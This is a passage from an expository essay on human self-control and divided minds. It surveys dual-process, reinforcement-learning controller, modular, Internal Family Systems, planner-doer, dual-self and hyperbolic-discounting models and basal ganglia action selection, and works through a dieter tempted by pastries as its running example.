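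Miller's later work raised a problem for any model that gives an appetite a single strength. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats when the food was palatable, but they worked less hard for food and were less willing to eat food that tasted bad. Their approach line is higher than normal on one test and lower on the others. Miller also argued that an appetite blocked at one goal tends to move to a substitute that is similar enough to the original to be attractive but different enough not to cause fear. A dieter who is too afraid to enter the bakery may buy a muesli bar at the newsagent's. Her fear stopped her from buying a pastry, but her hunger still determined what she did next.

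### Hot and cool systems

Miller's two tendencies differ only in direction and slope, but later psychologists proposed subsystems that differ in kind. In *A Hot/Cool-System Analysis of Delay of Gratification* (1999), Janet Metcalfe and Walter Mischel described a cool system, which handles knowledge and planning, and a hot system, which produces quick emotional reactions. They wanted to explain Mischel's experiments, in which preschool children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited.

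In Metcalfe and Mischel's account of delayed gratification, the cool system represents a marshmallow through facts about it, such as its being white and round. The hot system represents it through the response it provokes, such as wanting to eat it. The two representations are linked, so activity in one can spread to the other. If the hot representation becomes active enough, the child takes the marshmallow. The child can delay this by thinking of something else or by thinking about the marshmallow in a cool way, for example as a little cloud.

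The balance between the systems depends on age and stress. The hot system develops early in life and the cool system later, which would explain why older children wait longer. Mild stress may help the cool system, but high stress weakens it and strengthens the hot one. The theory therefore puts no fixed limit on the hot system. Under enough stress, the hot system would control behaviour completely, and would lose that control as the person calmed down. This temporary capture fits a dieter who buys pastries only after terrible days at work. But the theory has no scale for stress, so it can't predict how much stress would make the dieter buy them.

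Children waited longer when the experimenters suggested cool ways of thinking about the treats. Metcalfe and Mischel's theory predicts this result, but Henden's ordinary mechanisms would also produce it. If attention to the taste of something increases the desire for it, a child with a single motivational system would also find it easier to wait while imagining clouds.

### Reflection and impulse

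The reflective–impulsive model, which Fritz Strack and Roland Deutsch published in 2004, describes how two systems can both control a person's behavior. The impulsive system, which is always running, is a network of associations built up by experience. The smell of a bakery activates the idea of pastry, which activates the movements that usually follow, and hunger makes all of this easier. The reflective system, which needs attention, works with statements that a person takes to be true or false, such as "I have already had breakfast", and derives decisions from them.

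Both systems act on the same stored patterns of behaviour, which Strack and Deutsch call schemas. Smell and hunger activate the schema for reaching for a bun, the dieter's decision activates the schema for walking on, and she does whichever becomes active enough. Wirth and colleagues note in *Attracted by rewards* that researchers in this tradition typically assume that self-control replaces the impulsive tendency with another action that serves the more important goal. The dieter's decision may leave the impulse as strong as it was.

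The reflective system can limit an impulse only as far as it can activate a rival action, and it does this less strongly when attention is elsewhere. Malte Friese and colleagues tested this in 2008. People's automatic associations with foods predicted their choices better when they were occupied with another task, and their stated attitudes predicted their choices better when they were not. But the experiment concerned ordinary snacks and could not establish that distraction makes an impulse irresistible.

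Reaction times give similar support. *Overcoming Automatic Behavioral Tendencies in Approach‐Avoidance Conflict Decisions* describes an experiment in which people learned that some signals predicted a reward and others a threat. They were quick to approach the first and avoid the second, and much slower when they had to do the reverse. When a signal predicted both a reward and a threat, acting against the usual tendency became easier. The delay suggests that people had to overcome that tendency, but a single system would presumably also take longer to choose an action it had reason to reject.

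### Do the features belong together?

Both models are dual-process theories, which usually describe fast thinking as effortless, unconscious and hard to control, and slow thinking as the opposite. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009) that the evidence doesn't establish two separate systems with these properties. David Melnikoff and John Bargh added in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the properties don't reliably occur together.

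Four yes-or-no properties can combine in sixteen ways, but a strict two-type theory allows only two of those combinations. Skilled typing is one exception, because a typist finds the keys quickly and with little effort, but she means to type and can stop whenever she likes. The dieter may be another. She turns into the bakery without having to think about it, yet she knows that she is doing it and could turn around if her phone rang.

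Defenders replied that few of them hold the theory this objection targets. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already argued in 2013 that the two types are defined only by whether a process needs working memory, the limited capacity for holding things in mind. Speed and the other properties often accompany that need but don't have to. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues made much the same reply to Melnikoff and Bargh.

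This reply preserves the distinction, but the distinction then implies much less about control than it seemed to. If effortless processes need not be hard to control, researchers can't infer from how fast a craving arises that it is hard to resist. They would have to test that separately, for instance by raising the price of the pastry. Ilie and Jaeggi report a related argument by the psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz that "automatic" describes how a process appears to the person who has it and explains little about how the mechanism works.

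### Three controllers

Learning researchers define their subsystems by the calculation each performs, which avoids part of this problem. They usually distinguish three controllers, matching the hardwired, habitual and deliberative systems in the earlier explanation of akrasia. The hardwired controller, called Pavlovian, can keep producing a response despite its consequences. For example, pigeons peck at a light that signals food even when pecking cancels the food. The habitual controller stores a value for each action in a given situation, while the deliberative one, called goal-directed, estimates the current value of an action's likely result.

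Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses whichever controller, habitual or goal-directed, has the less uncertain estimates. Suppose the dieter's habitual controller values going into the bakery at 8 and walking past at 3, with a margin of error of 4. Her goal-directed controller values going in at 2 and walking past at 5, with a margin of error of 1. She walks past, because the goal-directed controller is less uncertain and gives walking past the higher value. The habitual controller's 8 is the highest value either controller gives, but it has no effect on her choice.

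The uncertainties change with practice. Habitual values are averages over past results, so they are unreliable until the animal has had a lot of experience. The goal-directed controller makes better use of a little experience, but it predicts results through a chain of events, and each step adds errors that practice doesn't remove. It should therefore have the advantage early in training and lose it later, though it should keep it longer for actions that lead directly to food, because the chain is short. This matches earlier experiments in which rats, after long training, still pressed a lever for food they no longer wanted but were less willing to go to the tray where it arrived.

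The essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a 2010 review by Peter Redgrave and colleagues that lists other conditions under which habits take over. Some fit the proposal well. For example, a driver can talk on the phone while the road is predictable, but goal-directed control returns when someone steps in front of the car. Stress fits less well. According to the review, urgency favours habits because they are fast, and that reason concerns how long a calculation takes more than how certain its result is.

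Evidence from people is mixed. Daw and colleagues found in 2011 that people's choices in a gambling task reflected both kinds of calculation at once, so neither controller took over. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people's behaviour habitual by training them for longer. Some everyday habits may take years of repetition, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but the failures still leave the theory with weaker support in people than in animals.

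The proposal limits a strong appetite in an unusual way, because wanting something more strongly doesn't by itself give either controller more power. But it leaves out much of the dieter's problem. Both controllers pursue reward but estimate it differently. Her wish for pastry and her wish to lose weight could both be inputs to the goal-directed controller, and the theory doesn't explain which would prevail.

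### Minds with many modules

The mind may have far more than two or three subsystems. When the philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the idea of mental modules in 1983, he meant mainly the systems behind perception. As Ilie and Jaeggi describe his criteria, a module is fast and automatic, deals with one kind of information, and cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Fodor did not consider reasoning and decision-making modular. Evolutionary psychologists later used the word for any mechanism that natural selection has specialised for some task, even if it is slow, spread across the brain, or open to information from elsewhere.

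In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), Robert Kurzban applied this broader idea to inconsistency and self-control. He argued that different modules can hold contradictory information, and that no module is the self that owns the others. He compared the modules that produce talk and explanations to a press office rather than a president. If a dieter says on Monday that she has given up sugar and then eats a bun on Tuesday, Kurzban would see no need to ask which reflected her real belief, because different modules were active on the two days.

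In this account, choice depends mostly on context. The smell of a bakery, a friend's presence or an empty stomach activates some modules and not others. A module can therefore influence choice only in situations that activate it, though these can include situations it didn't evolve for. Ilie and Jaeggi give the example of face recognition, which also responds to caricatures. By the same reasoning, a mechanism that evolved for ripe fruit might respond to icing.

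In his book, Kurzban argues for a way of explaining behaviour, and parts of his argument are hard to test. One difficulty is that nobody has an agreed way to count modules, which Ilie and Jaeggi call the grain problem. Their best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from brain damage. A patient known as DF could grasp objects that she could not visually recognise, while another, RV, could see objects but not reach for them properly. Such cases show that one ability can fail without the other, but they don't show that motives are separate in the same way, or what happens when two intact motives conflict.

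Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that no part of the mind should be able to take over. In a passage from *The Society of Mind* that *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* reprints, he describes imagining that a rival was about to solve the dull problem he was working on, and using his anger to hold off sleep. He says he needed this roundabout method because direct control would be fatal. A species that could switch off hunger or pain at will would soon die out, and so would one in which a single part could seize control and keep it. This is a plausible reason to expect permanent dominance to be rare, but it doesn't count against a part taking control temporarily, which can keep an animal alive when a predator is near.

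### Internal Family Systems

Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy in the 1980s. It treats the parts of a person's mind as if they were members of a family. Exiles carry painful memories. Two kinds of protectors keep that pain out of awareness: managers, which try to prevent it from arising, and firefighters, which react once it does, for example with drinking or a binge. Schwartz also describes a calm, compassionate Self that is not a part and that ought to lead. When a part takes over, the therapist helps the patient step back from it and ask what it fears would happen if it stopped.

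*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* translates this into a model of decision-making. A planning subagent looks for the best action, and a protector overrides it whenever the action resembles something that once went badly. In the essay's hypothetical example, a man called Eric learned as a child that disagreeing was dangerous. One protector makes him say yes to every request. This leaves him with too much to do, so a second makes him avoid people who might ask for anything. When that fails, a third produces exhaustion, which gives him an acceptable excuse. In this model, Eric can change only if the new behaviour seems better on the whole, no heavily weighted protector blocks it, and he has enough slack in his life to try it.

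A protector of this kind has a very strong veto, and neither the therapy nor the essay gives an upper limit on its strength. The protector's weight is also hard to measure independently. If the only evidence that Eric's protector has a heavy weight is that he keeps saying yes, the weight can't explain why he does.

Clinical trials have tested whether Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy helps. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to an IFS programme or to education about their illness. A year after the programme ended, the IFS group still had less self-reported joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression, but there was no lasting difference in anxiety or disease activity. Shelley Haddock and colleagues (2017) compared IFS with other treatments, mainly established talking therapies, in 37 female college students with depression. Both groups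 improved, with no significant difference between them. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues treated 17 adults who had post-traumatic stress disorder after several kinds of childhood trauma. A month after treatment, most no longer met the criteria for the diagnosis, but there was no comparison group, so some might have recovered anyway.

These small studies support at most the conclusion that IFS can help some patients. They provide almost no evidence that exiles and protectors exist. An arthritis patient may feel better because a therapist listened to her for months, or because she became kinder to herself, and neither explanation requires that she contain several agents. In the depression trial, patients did about as well in treatments that don't rely on Schwartz's theory of parts. A better test would give two groups the same hours, exercises and encouragement, but ask only one to treat their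 fears and urges as parts with aims of their own. Even if that group did better, the result wouldn't show that parts exist, because talking to a fear as though it were a person might help even if the fear is nothing like one.

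## Economic models of a person divided against himself or herself

Economists who divide a person into parts can at least measure the conflict between them by asking what one part gives up to restrain another, whereas nobody has found a way to measure the strength of Schwartz's protectors. Their interest grew out of a puzzle about saving. American banks used to offer Christmas clubs, accounts that customers paid into every week and could not withdraw from until December. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, point out that for many years these clubs paid no interest, so an ordinary savings account looked better in every way. In standard economic theory, nobody gains by giving up options, but the customers seem to have wanted their money out of reach when they would have liked to spend it.

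### A planner and her doers

Shefrin and Thaler explain this by treating a person as an organisation. It has one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a separate doer for each period, who cares only about that period and controls spending in it. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend it at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the published version of this model among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

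The planner can't spend or save anything herself, but she can influence a doer in two ways. She can impose a rule that removes options, as a Christmas club does, or she can let the doer choose freely and make indulgence less pleasant, for example through guilt. Guilt is wasteful because it also spoils whatever the doer still consumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dieter would get 6 units of enjoyment from a first pastry, 4 from a second and 2 from a third, and that only the third would harm her later, by 5 units. A rule of two pastries a day takes away 2 units of enjoyment and prevents 5 units of harm. Guilt has to take just over 2 units from every pastry before she refuses the third, so she also loses just over 4 on the two she eats. Guilt therefore takes away more than 6 units of enjoyment to prevent 5 units of harm, and the planner does better to let her eat all three than to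 use it.

The doer's appetite wins here because restraining it would sacrifice more utility than it would save, and the model sets no other limit on the planner's control. Restraining a stronger appetite takes a larger sacrifice, but the planner will accept a larger one when it has more to lose.

Rules look much easier than guilt in this example, but many rules need outside help, which is one reason people still rely on guilt. A clinic can refuse to feed a patient for two weeks, but hardly for life. Rules also handle exceptions poorly, such as a slice of cake at a sister's wedding. People do keep some rules on their own, and Shefrin and Thaler found signs of this in banking. Some customers took out loans secured on their own savings, at a higher rate of interest than the savings earned, when they could have withdrawn the money instead. The gap between the two rates is roughly what they paid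 to keep a rule against touching their savings.

The planner's authority is harder to justify. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three, he has reason to buy fish for dinner only if his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. A dieter's regret after eating a pastry seems to make the planner's authority easier to justify, but at seventy she may also regret the pastries she refused. The model assumes that the planner has taken this later regret into account.

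### Putting a number on restraint

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, give the cost of restraint a definite form. Their short-run self and long-run self enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In the simplest version,

cost of self-control = γ(T − u),

where T is the immediate enjoyment of the most tempting option available, u is the immediate enjoyment of the option chosen, and γ measures how hard the person finds self-control. She also gives up the enjoyment itself, so she resists only if the future benefit of resisting is greater than

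(1 + γ)(T − u).

Suppose a pastry would give the dieter 10 units of enjoyment now and an apple 4, and that γ is 0.5. If she chooses the apple, she gives up 6 units of enjoyment and spends effort equivalent to another 3, so the benefit to her diet has to be worth more than 9. If self-control were effortless, the benefit would only have to exceed 6. When it is between 6 and 9, she therefore eats a pastry that she would have refused if self-control took no effort. The width of this range measures the extra control her appetite has over her. The range widens as she gets hungrier, and the formula sets no limit on its width.

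Applied to saving, the same model does produce a limit. Fudenberg and Levine consider someone who lives off her wealth and for whom every halving of her spending hurts equally. If δ is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one, she saves a fixed share of her wealth,

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ)).

With δ at 0.9, she saves 90% if self-control takes no effort, 82% if γ is 1, and 45% if γ is 10. The share keeps falling as γ rises but never reaches zero, because having nothing to spend later would be unboundedly bad for her. This result depends heavily on the assumption about halving. The same limit need not apply to someone tempted by a pastry, because giving in would not be unboundedly bad.

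Most people don't carry all their wealth with them, and Fudenberg and Levine's next version takes this into account. The person visits a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and later a nightclub, where there is. At the bank she withdraws exactly what she thinks she should spend, so she needs no self-control at the nightclub. If she has $300 in her pocket, she spends all of an unexpected cash windfall of up to about $15 when γ is 0.05, or up to about $105 when γ is 0.35. She saves nearly all of a small sum that arrives in her bank account instead. Her short-run self therefore has complete control over small cash windfalls but only partial control over larger ones, part of which she saves.

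In the model, the short-run self cares only about the current period, so the model's predictions depend too heavily on how long a period lasts. If a period lasts a minute, a dieter isn't tempted at all by a pastry she must wait two minutes for. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), who invented the model, show in *Timing and Self-Control* that this problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the near future. They also add a mental resource whose level depends on how much self-control a person has recently used. A dieter who has been patient with her colleagues all day may then find the same pastry harder to refuse at six than at noon.

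### Cues and the hot mode

Fudenberg and Levine assume that enough effort can overcome any temptation. They note that without this assumption some acts of restraint could require infinite effort, and their model would be closer to the one in Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). In that model, a person in a cold mode considers all her options and their consequences. A cue such as a familiar bar can put her into a hot mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of what she prefers. Past use makes her more sensitive to cues. She knows this, and in the cold mode she can choose a way of life that makes the hot mode less likely.

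The model might apply to the dieter as follows. If she walks past the bakery, the smell has a 40% chance of putting her into the hot mode, in which she eats a pastry that sets her back by 20 units. Her expected loss is 8 units. A side street cuts the chance to 10% but takes extra time and walking, which she counts as a loss of 4 units, so her expected loss is 6. She takes the side street and still eats a pastry one day in ten. If the extra time and walking were a loss of 7 units, she would walk past the bakery and accept the greater risk. She therefore has some control over how often the hot mode occurs, although her appetite fully controls her choice when it does.

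In this model, raising the price of a pastry from three dollars to thirty does not stop someone in the hot mode, though it gives her a stronger reason to take the side street. Bernheim and Rangel (2005) argue in *From neuroscience to public policy* that taxes on addictive drugs can therefore sometimes do more harm than good, because people who buy the drug regardless become poorer but no healthier.

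They support the model partly with figures on American smokers. In 2000, 70% of smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% went at least a day without smoking while trying to quit, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. They also describe addicts who admit themselves to locked clinics because they expect cravings and don't trust themselves to resist. These facts show that people foresee their own lapses, but not that anyone in a lapse would pay any price. The model assumes that, much as Frankfurt stipulated his addicts' cravings. A smoker with a high but finite γ would also fail to quit and might also admit herself to a locked clinic.

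Later models have relaxed the assumption that control is all or nothing. In *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a cue gives a hot self more weight in the decision. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* addresses another gap in earlier models, which did not explain why many addicts eventually recover on their own. It adds a process that, as the user ages, makes the drug less rewarding and strengthens the cognitive control that competes with the urge. If that is right, a bar that reliably triggers someone's drinking at twenty-five may have little effect on her at forty-five.

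### Ainslie and the pull of the near

*"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that a smoker can act like two different people, one who hopes to stay healthy into old age and one who loves cigarettes. George Ainslie, the psychiatrist whose term "interests" Foxall borrowed, thinks a single way of valuing rewards could produce both, in which case the smoker would be one person whose preferences change with how close she is to a cigarette.

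An earlier result by the economist Robert Strotz explains why distance matters. As Shefrin and Thaler present it, a person who discounts the future exponentially, by the same percentage for each further day, has no reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. Any other pattern can make her change her mind. Ainslie's pattern is hyperbolic:

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present value of a reward, A is its size, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and slowly after that. Let k be 1 per day, and let someone choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes a day and a half later.

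| When the smaller reward is due | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| In ten days | 4.5 | 8 |
| In half a day | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Now | 50 | 40 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers the larger reward, but half a day before the smaller one is due, she changes her mind. The appetite therefore controls her choice only during that last half day. This period lengthens as the smaller reward increases. If the smaller reward were 90, she would start to prefer it twelve and a half days ahead, and if it were 100 or more, she would prefer it however far away it was.

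The window also gives her a way to resist. Suppose she faces the same choice every five days and decides the whole series at once, either always taking the smaller reward or always waiting for the larger one.

| Choices decided together | Total value of the smaller rewards | Total value of the larger rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

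With four choices bundled together she waits, even though the first smaller reward is available immediately. She would prefer the smaller reward only in that first pair, since the larger reward is already worth more to her in each later pair. Bundling would not change the choice of someone who discounted exponentially, because the ratio between the values of the two rewards would be the same in every pair.

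People bundle choices by adopting personal rules. Shefrin and Thaler describe Ainslie's version as a private side bet. One doughnut adds almost nothing to a dieter's weight, so she never has much reason to refuse the one in front of her. But if she believes that breaking her rule once would end it, she has to weigh that doughnut against the effect of a lifetime of doughnuts. The rule works without any part of her enforcing it, because she treats today's choice as a sign of what she will do later.

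The rule fails when she stops believing that her later choices will follow today's. In the example with four choices, she loses 10 today by waiting and gains about 11 on the three later choices. If she thinks the chance that those choices will follow today's is less than about 91%, she takes the 50. With ten choices, she gains almost 20 on the later ones, so a chance slightly above 50% is enough for her to wait. A long-standing rule can therefore survive much more doubt than a rule for the coming fortnight. Exceptions also weaken the rule. If a birthday doesn't count, eating cake that day predicts nothing about ordinary days, and soon she exempts Fridays too. A lapse gives her evidence that the rule won't hold, which makes the next lapse more likely. Someone who fears this may refuse even sensible exceptions, and the rule then starts to look like a compulsion.

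The philosopher Michael Bratman has questioned whether the bet makes sense. Eating a doughnut today doesn't cause a person to eat one tomorrow, so a rational person could apparently eat this one and start following her rule in the morning. Ainslie can reply that she would have the same thought in the morning. This seems psychologically right, whether or not it is logically sound.

Preference reversals don't prove that people discount hyperbolically, though, because they also occur in Fudenberg and Levine's model, which doesn't assume hyperbolic discounting. In that model, someone who chooses between one unit next month and two the month after faces no immediate temptation, so she picks the two. If she is offered one unit now or two next month, waiting requires self-control, which lowers her utility, so she may take the one.

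### A coordinator with limited information

In all these models, an appetite conflicts with a person's concern for her future. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) instead derives a limit on control from a shortage of information. Its model has three brain systems, each responsible for a task such as following speech or lifting an object, and a central coordinator that divides a fixed supply of oxygen and glucose among them. Each system performs worse the further its share falls short of its need. The coordinator aims to maximize total performance, but it has information about the needs of only one system, the one that handles simple movements. The other two can signal their needs only by using up what they receive.

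If the coordinator knew every need, it would spread the shortage over all three systems, and a system that needed more would always get more. This rule fails when needs are private, because a system could increase its share by overstating its need. A firm can discourage exaggeration by paying for honesty or fining people for lying, but the coordinator can offer only the resource itself. Under these conditions, the best rule gives each of the two systems with private needs whatever it requests, up to a cap. The cap depends on the other system's request, not its own, so a system gains nothing by exaggerating.

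The cap falls as the other system requests more, since each unit then becomes more valuable elsewhere, but it never falls below a guaranteed minimum. In one of Alonso and colleagues' examples, with numbers rounded, the total supply is 100 units. The system for simple movements could use all of it, and each of the other two is equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 100. Each of those two is guaranteed 20. If one requests only 5, the other can have up to 30. If both need 80, each gets 20, and a system that needs 100 gets no more than one that needs 80.

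The cap strictly limits a system's influence, because once the system reaches it, greater need has no effect. Caps are also efficient. In another example, they make the total shortfall in performance about 20% larger than it would be if the coordinator knew everything, while giving one system everything it requests makes the shortfall about 60% larger. But if a system has high needs in one period, the coordinator expects high needs in the next and raises its cap, so a system with persistently high needs gets more at the others' expense.

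The systems in Alonso and colleagues' model carry out tasks, and the result may not extend to appetites. The dieter can divide her attention between hunger and work, but she must either go into the bakery or stay out. Her hunger is also less private than the needs in the model, since her brain receives signals from her gut and fat tissue. Energy may not be the scarce resource either, because the brain's total consumption rises only slightly when a task gets harder. The mathematics would apply equally well to attention, as Alonso and colleagues point out, though attention is harder to measure than glucose.

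### One agent with unusual preferences

Economists can explain many of the same choices without dividing a person into separate selves. In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modeled a single agent who cares about which options she has as well as which one she chooses. If the options are dishes on a menu, each dish has a value on reflection, u, and a temptation value, v. She picks the dish with the highest u + v, and the menu is worth that dish's u + v minus the highest v on the menu.

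Let salad have a u of 10 and a v of 0, and let cake have a u of 4 and a v of 4. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and one with only cake is worth 4. If both are available, she picks the salad, because its u and v add up to 10 and the cake's add up to 8, but the menu is worth only 6. She would pay up to 4 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake, even though she would have resisted it. If the cake's v rises to 7, she gives in, and the menu is worth 4. The menu's value never falls below 4 however tempting the cake becomes, so temptation can never make her worse off than a menu with only cake.

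Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent joins Christmas clubs, avoids bakeries and sometimes gives in to temptation, all with one consistent set of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the basic version of their two-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, so no choice that fits that version could be evidence against the single agent. They also say that the two selves can be read as subsystems of one self, so the disagreement is partly about words.

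Some choices do contradict Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. Suppose that an apple, a bun and a slice of cake would give the dieter 2, 4 and 6 units of immediate enjoyment, but are worth 10, 7 and 2 to her overall, before any cost of self-control. That cost might equal the enjoyment she gives up, or it might rise faster, say as half the square of it. Subtracting it gives these values:

| Menu and cost of self-control | Apple | Bun | Cake |
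|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and bun, proportional cost | 8 | 7 | – |
| All three, proportional cost | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Apple and bun, rising cost | 8 | 7 | – |
| All three, rising cost | 2 | 5 | 2 |

If the cost is proportional, she takes the apple whether or not cake is available. If it rises faster, adding the cake makes her switch from the apple to the bun, although she never eats the cake. Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms rule out this switch. Fudenberg and Levine think faster-rising costs are realistic, and cite a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin in which people memorising a long number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people memorising a short one. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, they report that these costs also explain several oddities in how people choose between gambles.

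A single agent could also find each further bit of restraint harder, especially while remembering a number, so this pattern doesn't require two selves. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) gives an evolutionary reason to expect divided minds, though it doesn't settle the matter. In its model, two modules each recommend an action and a third selects one of the recommendations. A harmful mutation in one of the first two modules may have no effect, because the third can select the other's recommendation. In a fully connected mind, every mutation affects behaviour. Populations with the divided design therefore grow faster in the long run, at least in a stable environment. The model shows that a divided mind could be an advantage, but it assumes that the modules can fail independently.

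Better evidence would come from changing one supposed subsystem and leaving the other alone. If memorising a number weakens the dieter's restraint, it should make her eat more cake when cake conflicts with her diet, but it shouldn't change how much she would pay for cake on a day when she isn't dieting. Skipping lunch should raise the amount she would pay, but it shouldn't make her worse at resisting temptations unrelated to food. A theory with two subsystems predicts both results, while a single set of preferences could explain them only afterwards. Brain imaging, which Fudenberg and Levine cite as a sign that impulsive and planned choices involve different areas, would be stronger evidence if combined with results like these.

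The hot mode can be tested more directly. An experimenter could first check that the dieter would pay to avoid the smell of a pastry, then let her smell it and raise the price. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would refuse at some price, however strong the temptation, whereas a dieter in the hot mode would keep buying until she ran out of money.

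## How competing demands become one action: selection rules and simulations

In Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, a single subsystem determines what the dieter does. Most of the time, though, several subsystems are active at once, and her brain has to turn their demands into one movement. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) call this a selection problem and propose that the basal ganglia evolved as a central switch to solve it.

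A central switch reduces the number of connections needed between competing systems. Ten systems that suppress one another directly need 90 connections, because each must connect to the other nine. With a central switch, 20 are enough, since each system needs only one connection to the switch and one back.

### How the switch works

The switch works by releasing a brake. As *Decision-making and action selection in insects* explains, part of the basal ganglia constantly inhibits targets elsewhere in the brain, so at rest it holds back every action. Each possible action has its own channel through the switch. *Emergent structured transition from variation to repetition in a biologically-plausible model* describes the wiring, which selects an action in roughly four steps:

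1. Other parts of the brain send signals that favour particular actions. The strength of a signal acts as a bid.
2. Each bid reduces the inhibition in its own channel.
3. Each bid also increases the inhibition in all the channels, through a region called the subthalamic nucleus.
4. In the channel with the strongest bid, the reduction outweighs the increase, so that action goes ahead. In the others the increase wins out, and those actions stay suppressed.

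*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* gives a formula for how far a channel opens:

e = 1 − y/c,

where e is the share of a command that gets through, y is the inhibition in that channel, and c is the inhibition when there are no bids at all. The model keeps e between 0 and 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 20 and that each unit of a bid adds 1 to the inhibition in every channel and subtracts 4 from the inhibition in its own. If the bid for eating is 10 and the bid for drinking is 5, inhibition falls to zero in the eating channel and to 15 in the drinking channel. The whole command to eat gets through, along with a quarter of the command to drink. If the bid for eating then rises to 20, inhibition in the drinking channel rises to 25 and completely blocks the command to drink, although the animal is just as thirsty.

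As in Humphrys's model, only the relative strength of the bids matters. *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission* makes the same point about models of this kind. The switch itself does not limit hunger's influence, so a strong enough bid for eating would shut out any rival, though a stronger bid for fleeing would shut out eating.

*Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* argues that one channel per action is implausible when the number of possible actions is very large. In its model, the brain mixes all the available motor programs in proportion to how active their channels are, rather than picking a single winner. This fits the finding that reaches in different directions use many of the same neurons to different extents. With mixing, a subsystem that loses can still have some effect, so a hand reaching for a bun might drift toward the apple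 beside it. But the dieter can't mix going into the bakery with walking past it, so mixing seems more plausible for the details of a movement than for the choice between two incompatible ones.

Selection may also depend less on a central switch than the basal ganglia account suggests. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* discusses simulated creatures whose actions emerge from competition among parallel links between sensors and muscles, with no separate arbiter. An observer who saw only their orderly behaviour could easily conclude that they had an arbiter.

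### What a bid measures

The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet uses the lamprey, a simple fish, to explain the bidding idea. Regions of its brain bid for control with dopamine, a chemical messenger, and the highest bid determines what the fish does next. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reinterpreted these bids as evidence in a 2021 essay on willpower. In his version, when a predator is near, the region that controls fleeing has very strong evidence that fleeing is the best action, and the basal ganglia weigh this against the evidence for other actions.

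Alexander uses this to explain failures of willpower. A student's reasoning gives evidence for doing homework, and his past experience gives evidence for playing computer games, which have always been more fun. If the teacher threatens to fail him tomorrow, the evidence for homework gets stronger and may outweigh the evidence for games. Alexander suggests that alcohol produces abnormally strong evidence for drinking, so a drinker may know for years that he should stop but manage it only when the case for stopping becomes overwhelming.

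On this account, a craving has a large but limited influence, because enough evidence would outweigh it. But unless someone can measure the evidence before the drinker decides, the account fits almost any outcome. The explanation that attributes Eric's behaviour to his protectors has the same weakness.

Evidence about what is likely also can't be the whole story. A rabbit hears a rustle in the grass and is 95% sure that it is only the wind. If staying to graze is worth 10 when it is right and costs 1,000 when it is wrong, then staying has an expected value of

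0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5,

and the rabbit should run even though it is probably safe. Alexander's version can handle this case, because its evidence concerns which action is best, but then the stakes have already gone into the bid. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* makes them explicit. In its model the strength of a bid depends partly on how likely an action is to help and partly on how much the subsystem's concern matters. The two versions may be hard to tell apart by experiment, because a market of bids can carry out the same calculation as a weighing of evidence.

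Both versions need comparable bids, which raises the question of whether the brain has a common currency, a single scale of value for different needs. Glimcher presents the evolutionary case for one in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, quoting the biologist John Maynard Smith's remark that Darwinian fitness gives biology "a natural and genuinely one-dimensional scale". A meal, a drink and an escape all affect how many descendants an animal leaves, so natural selection acts on all three through the same quantity, whether or not the animal itself compares them.

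The animal's brain doesn't have to represent that scale. Economists proved long ago that anyone whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if she were maximising a single quantity, so consistent choices can't show that she calculates one. In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against the idea that the brain represents economic values at all. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues cite Hayden and Niv in questioning whether the brain uses a common currency. If it doesn't, saying that an animal's hunger is stronger than its thirst may have no meaning apart from the rule that turns both into an action.

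### One choice under different rules

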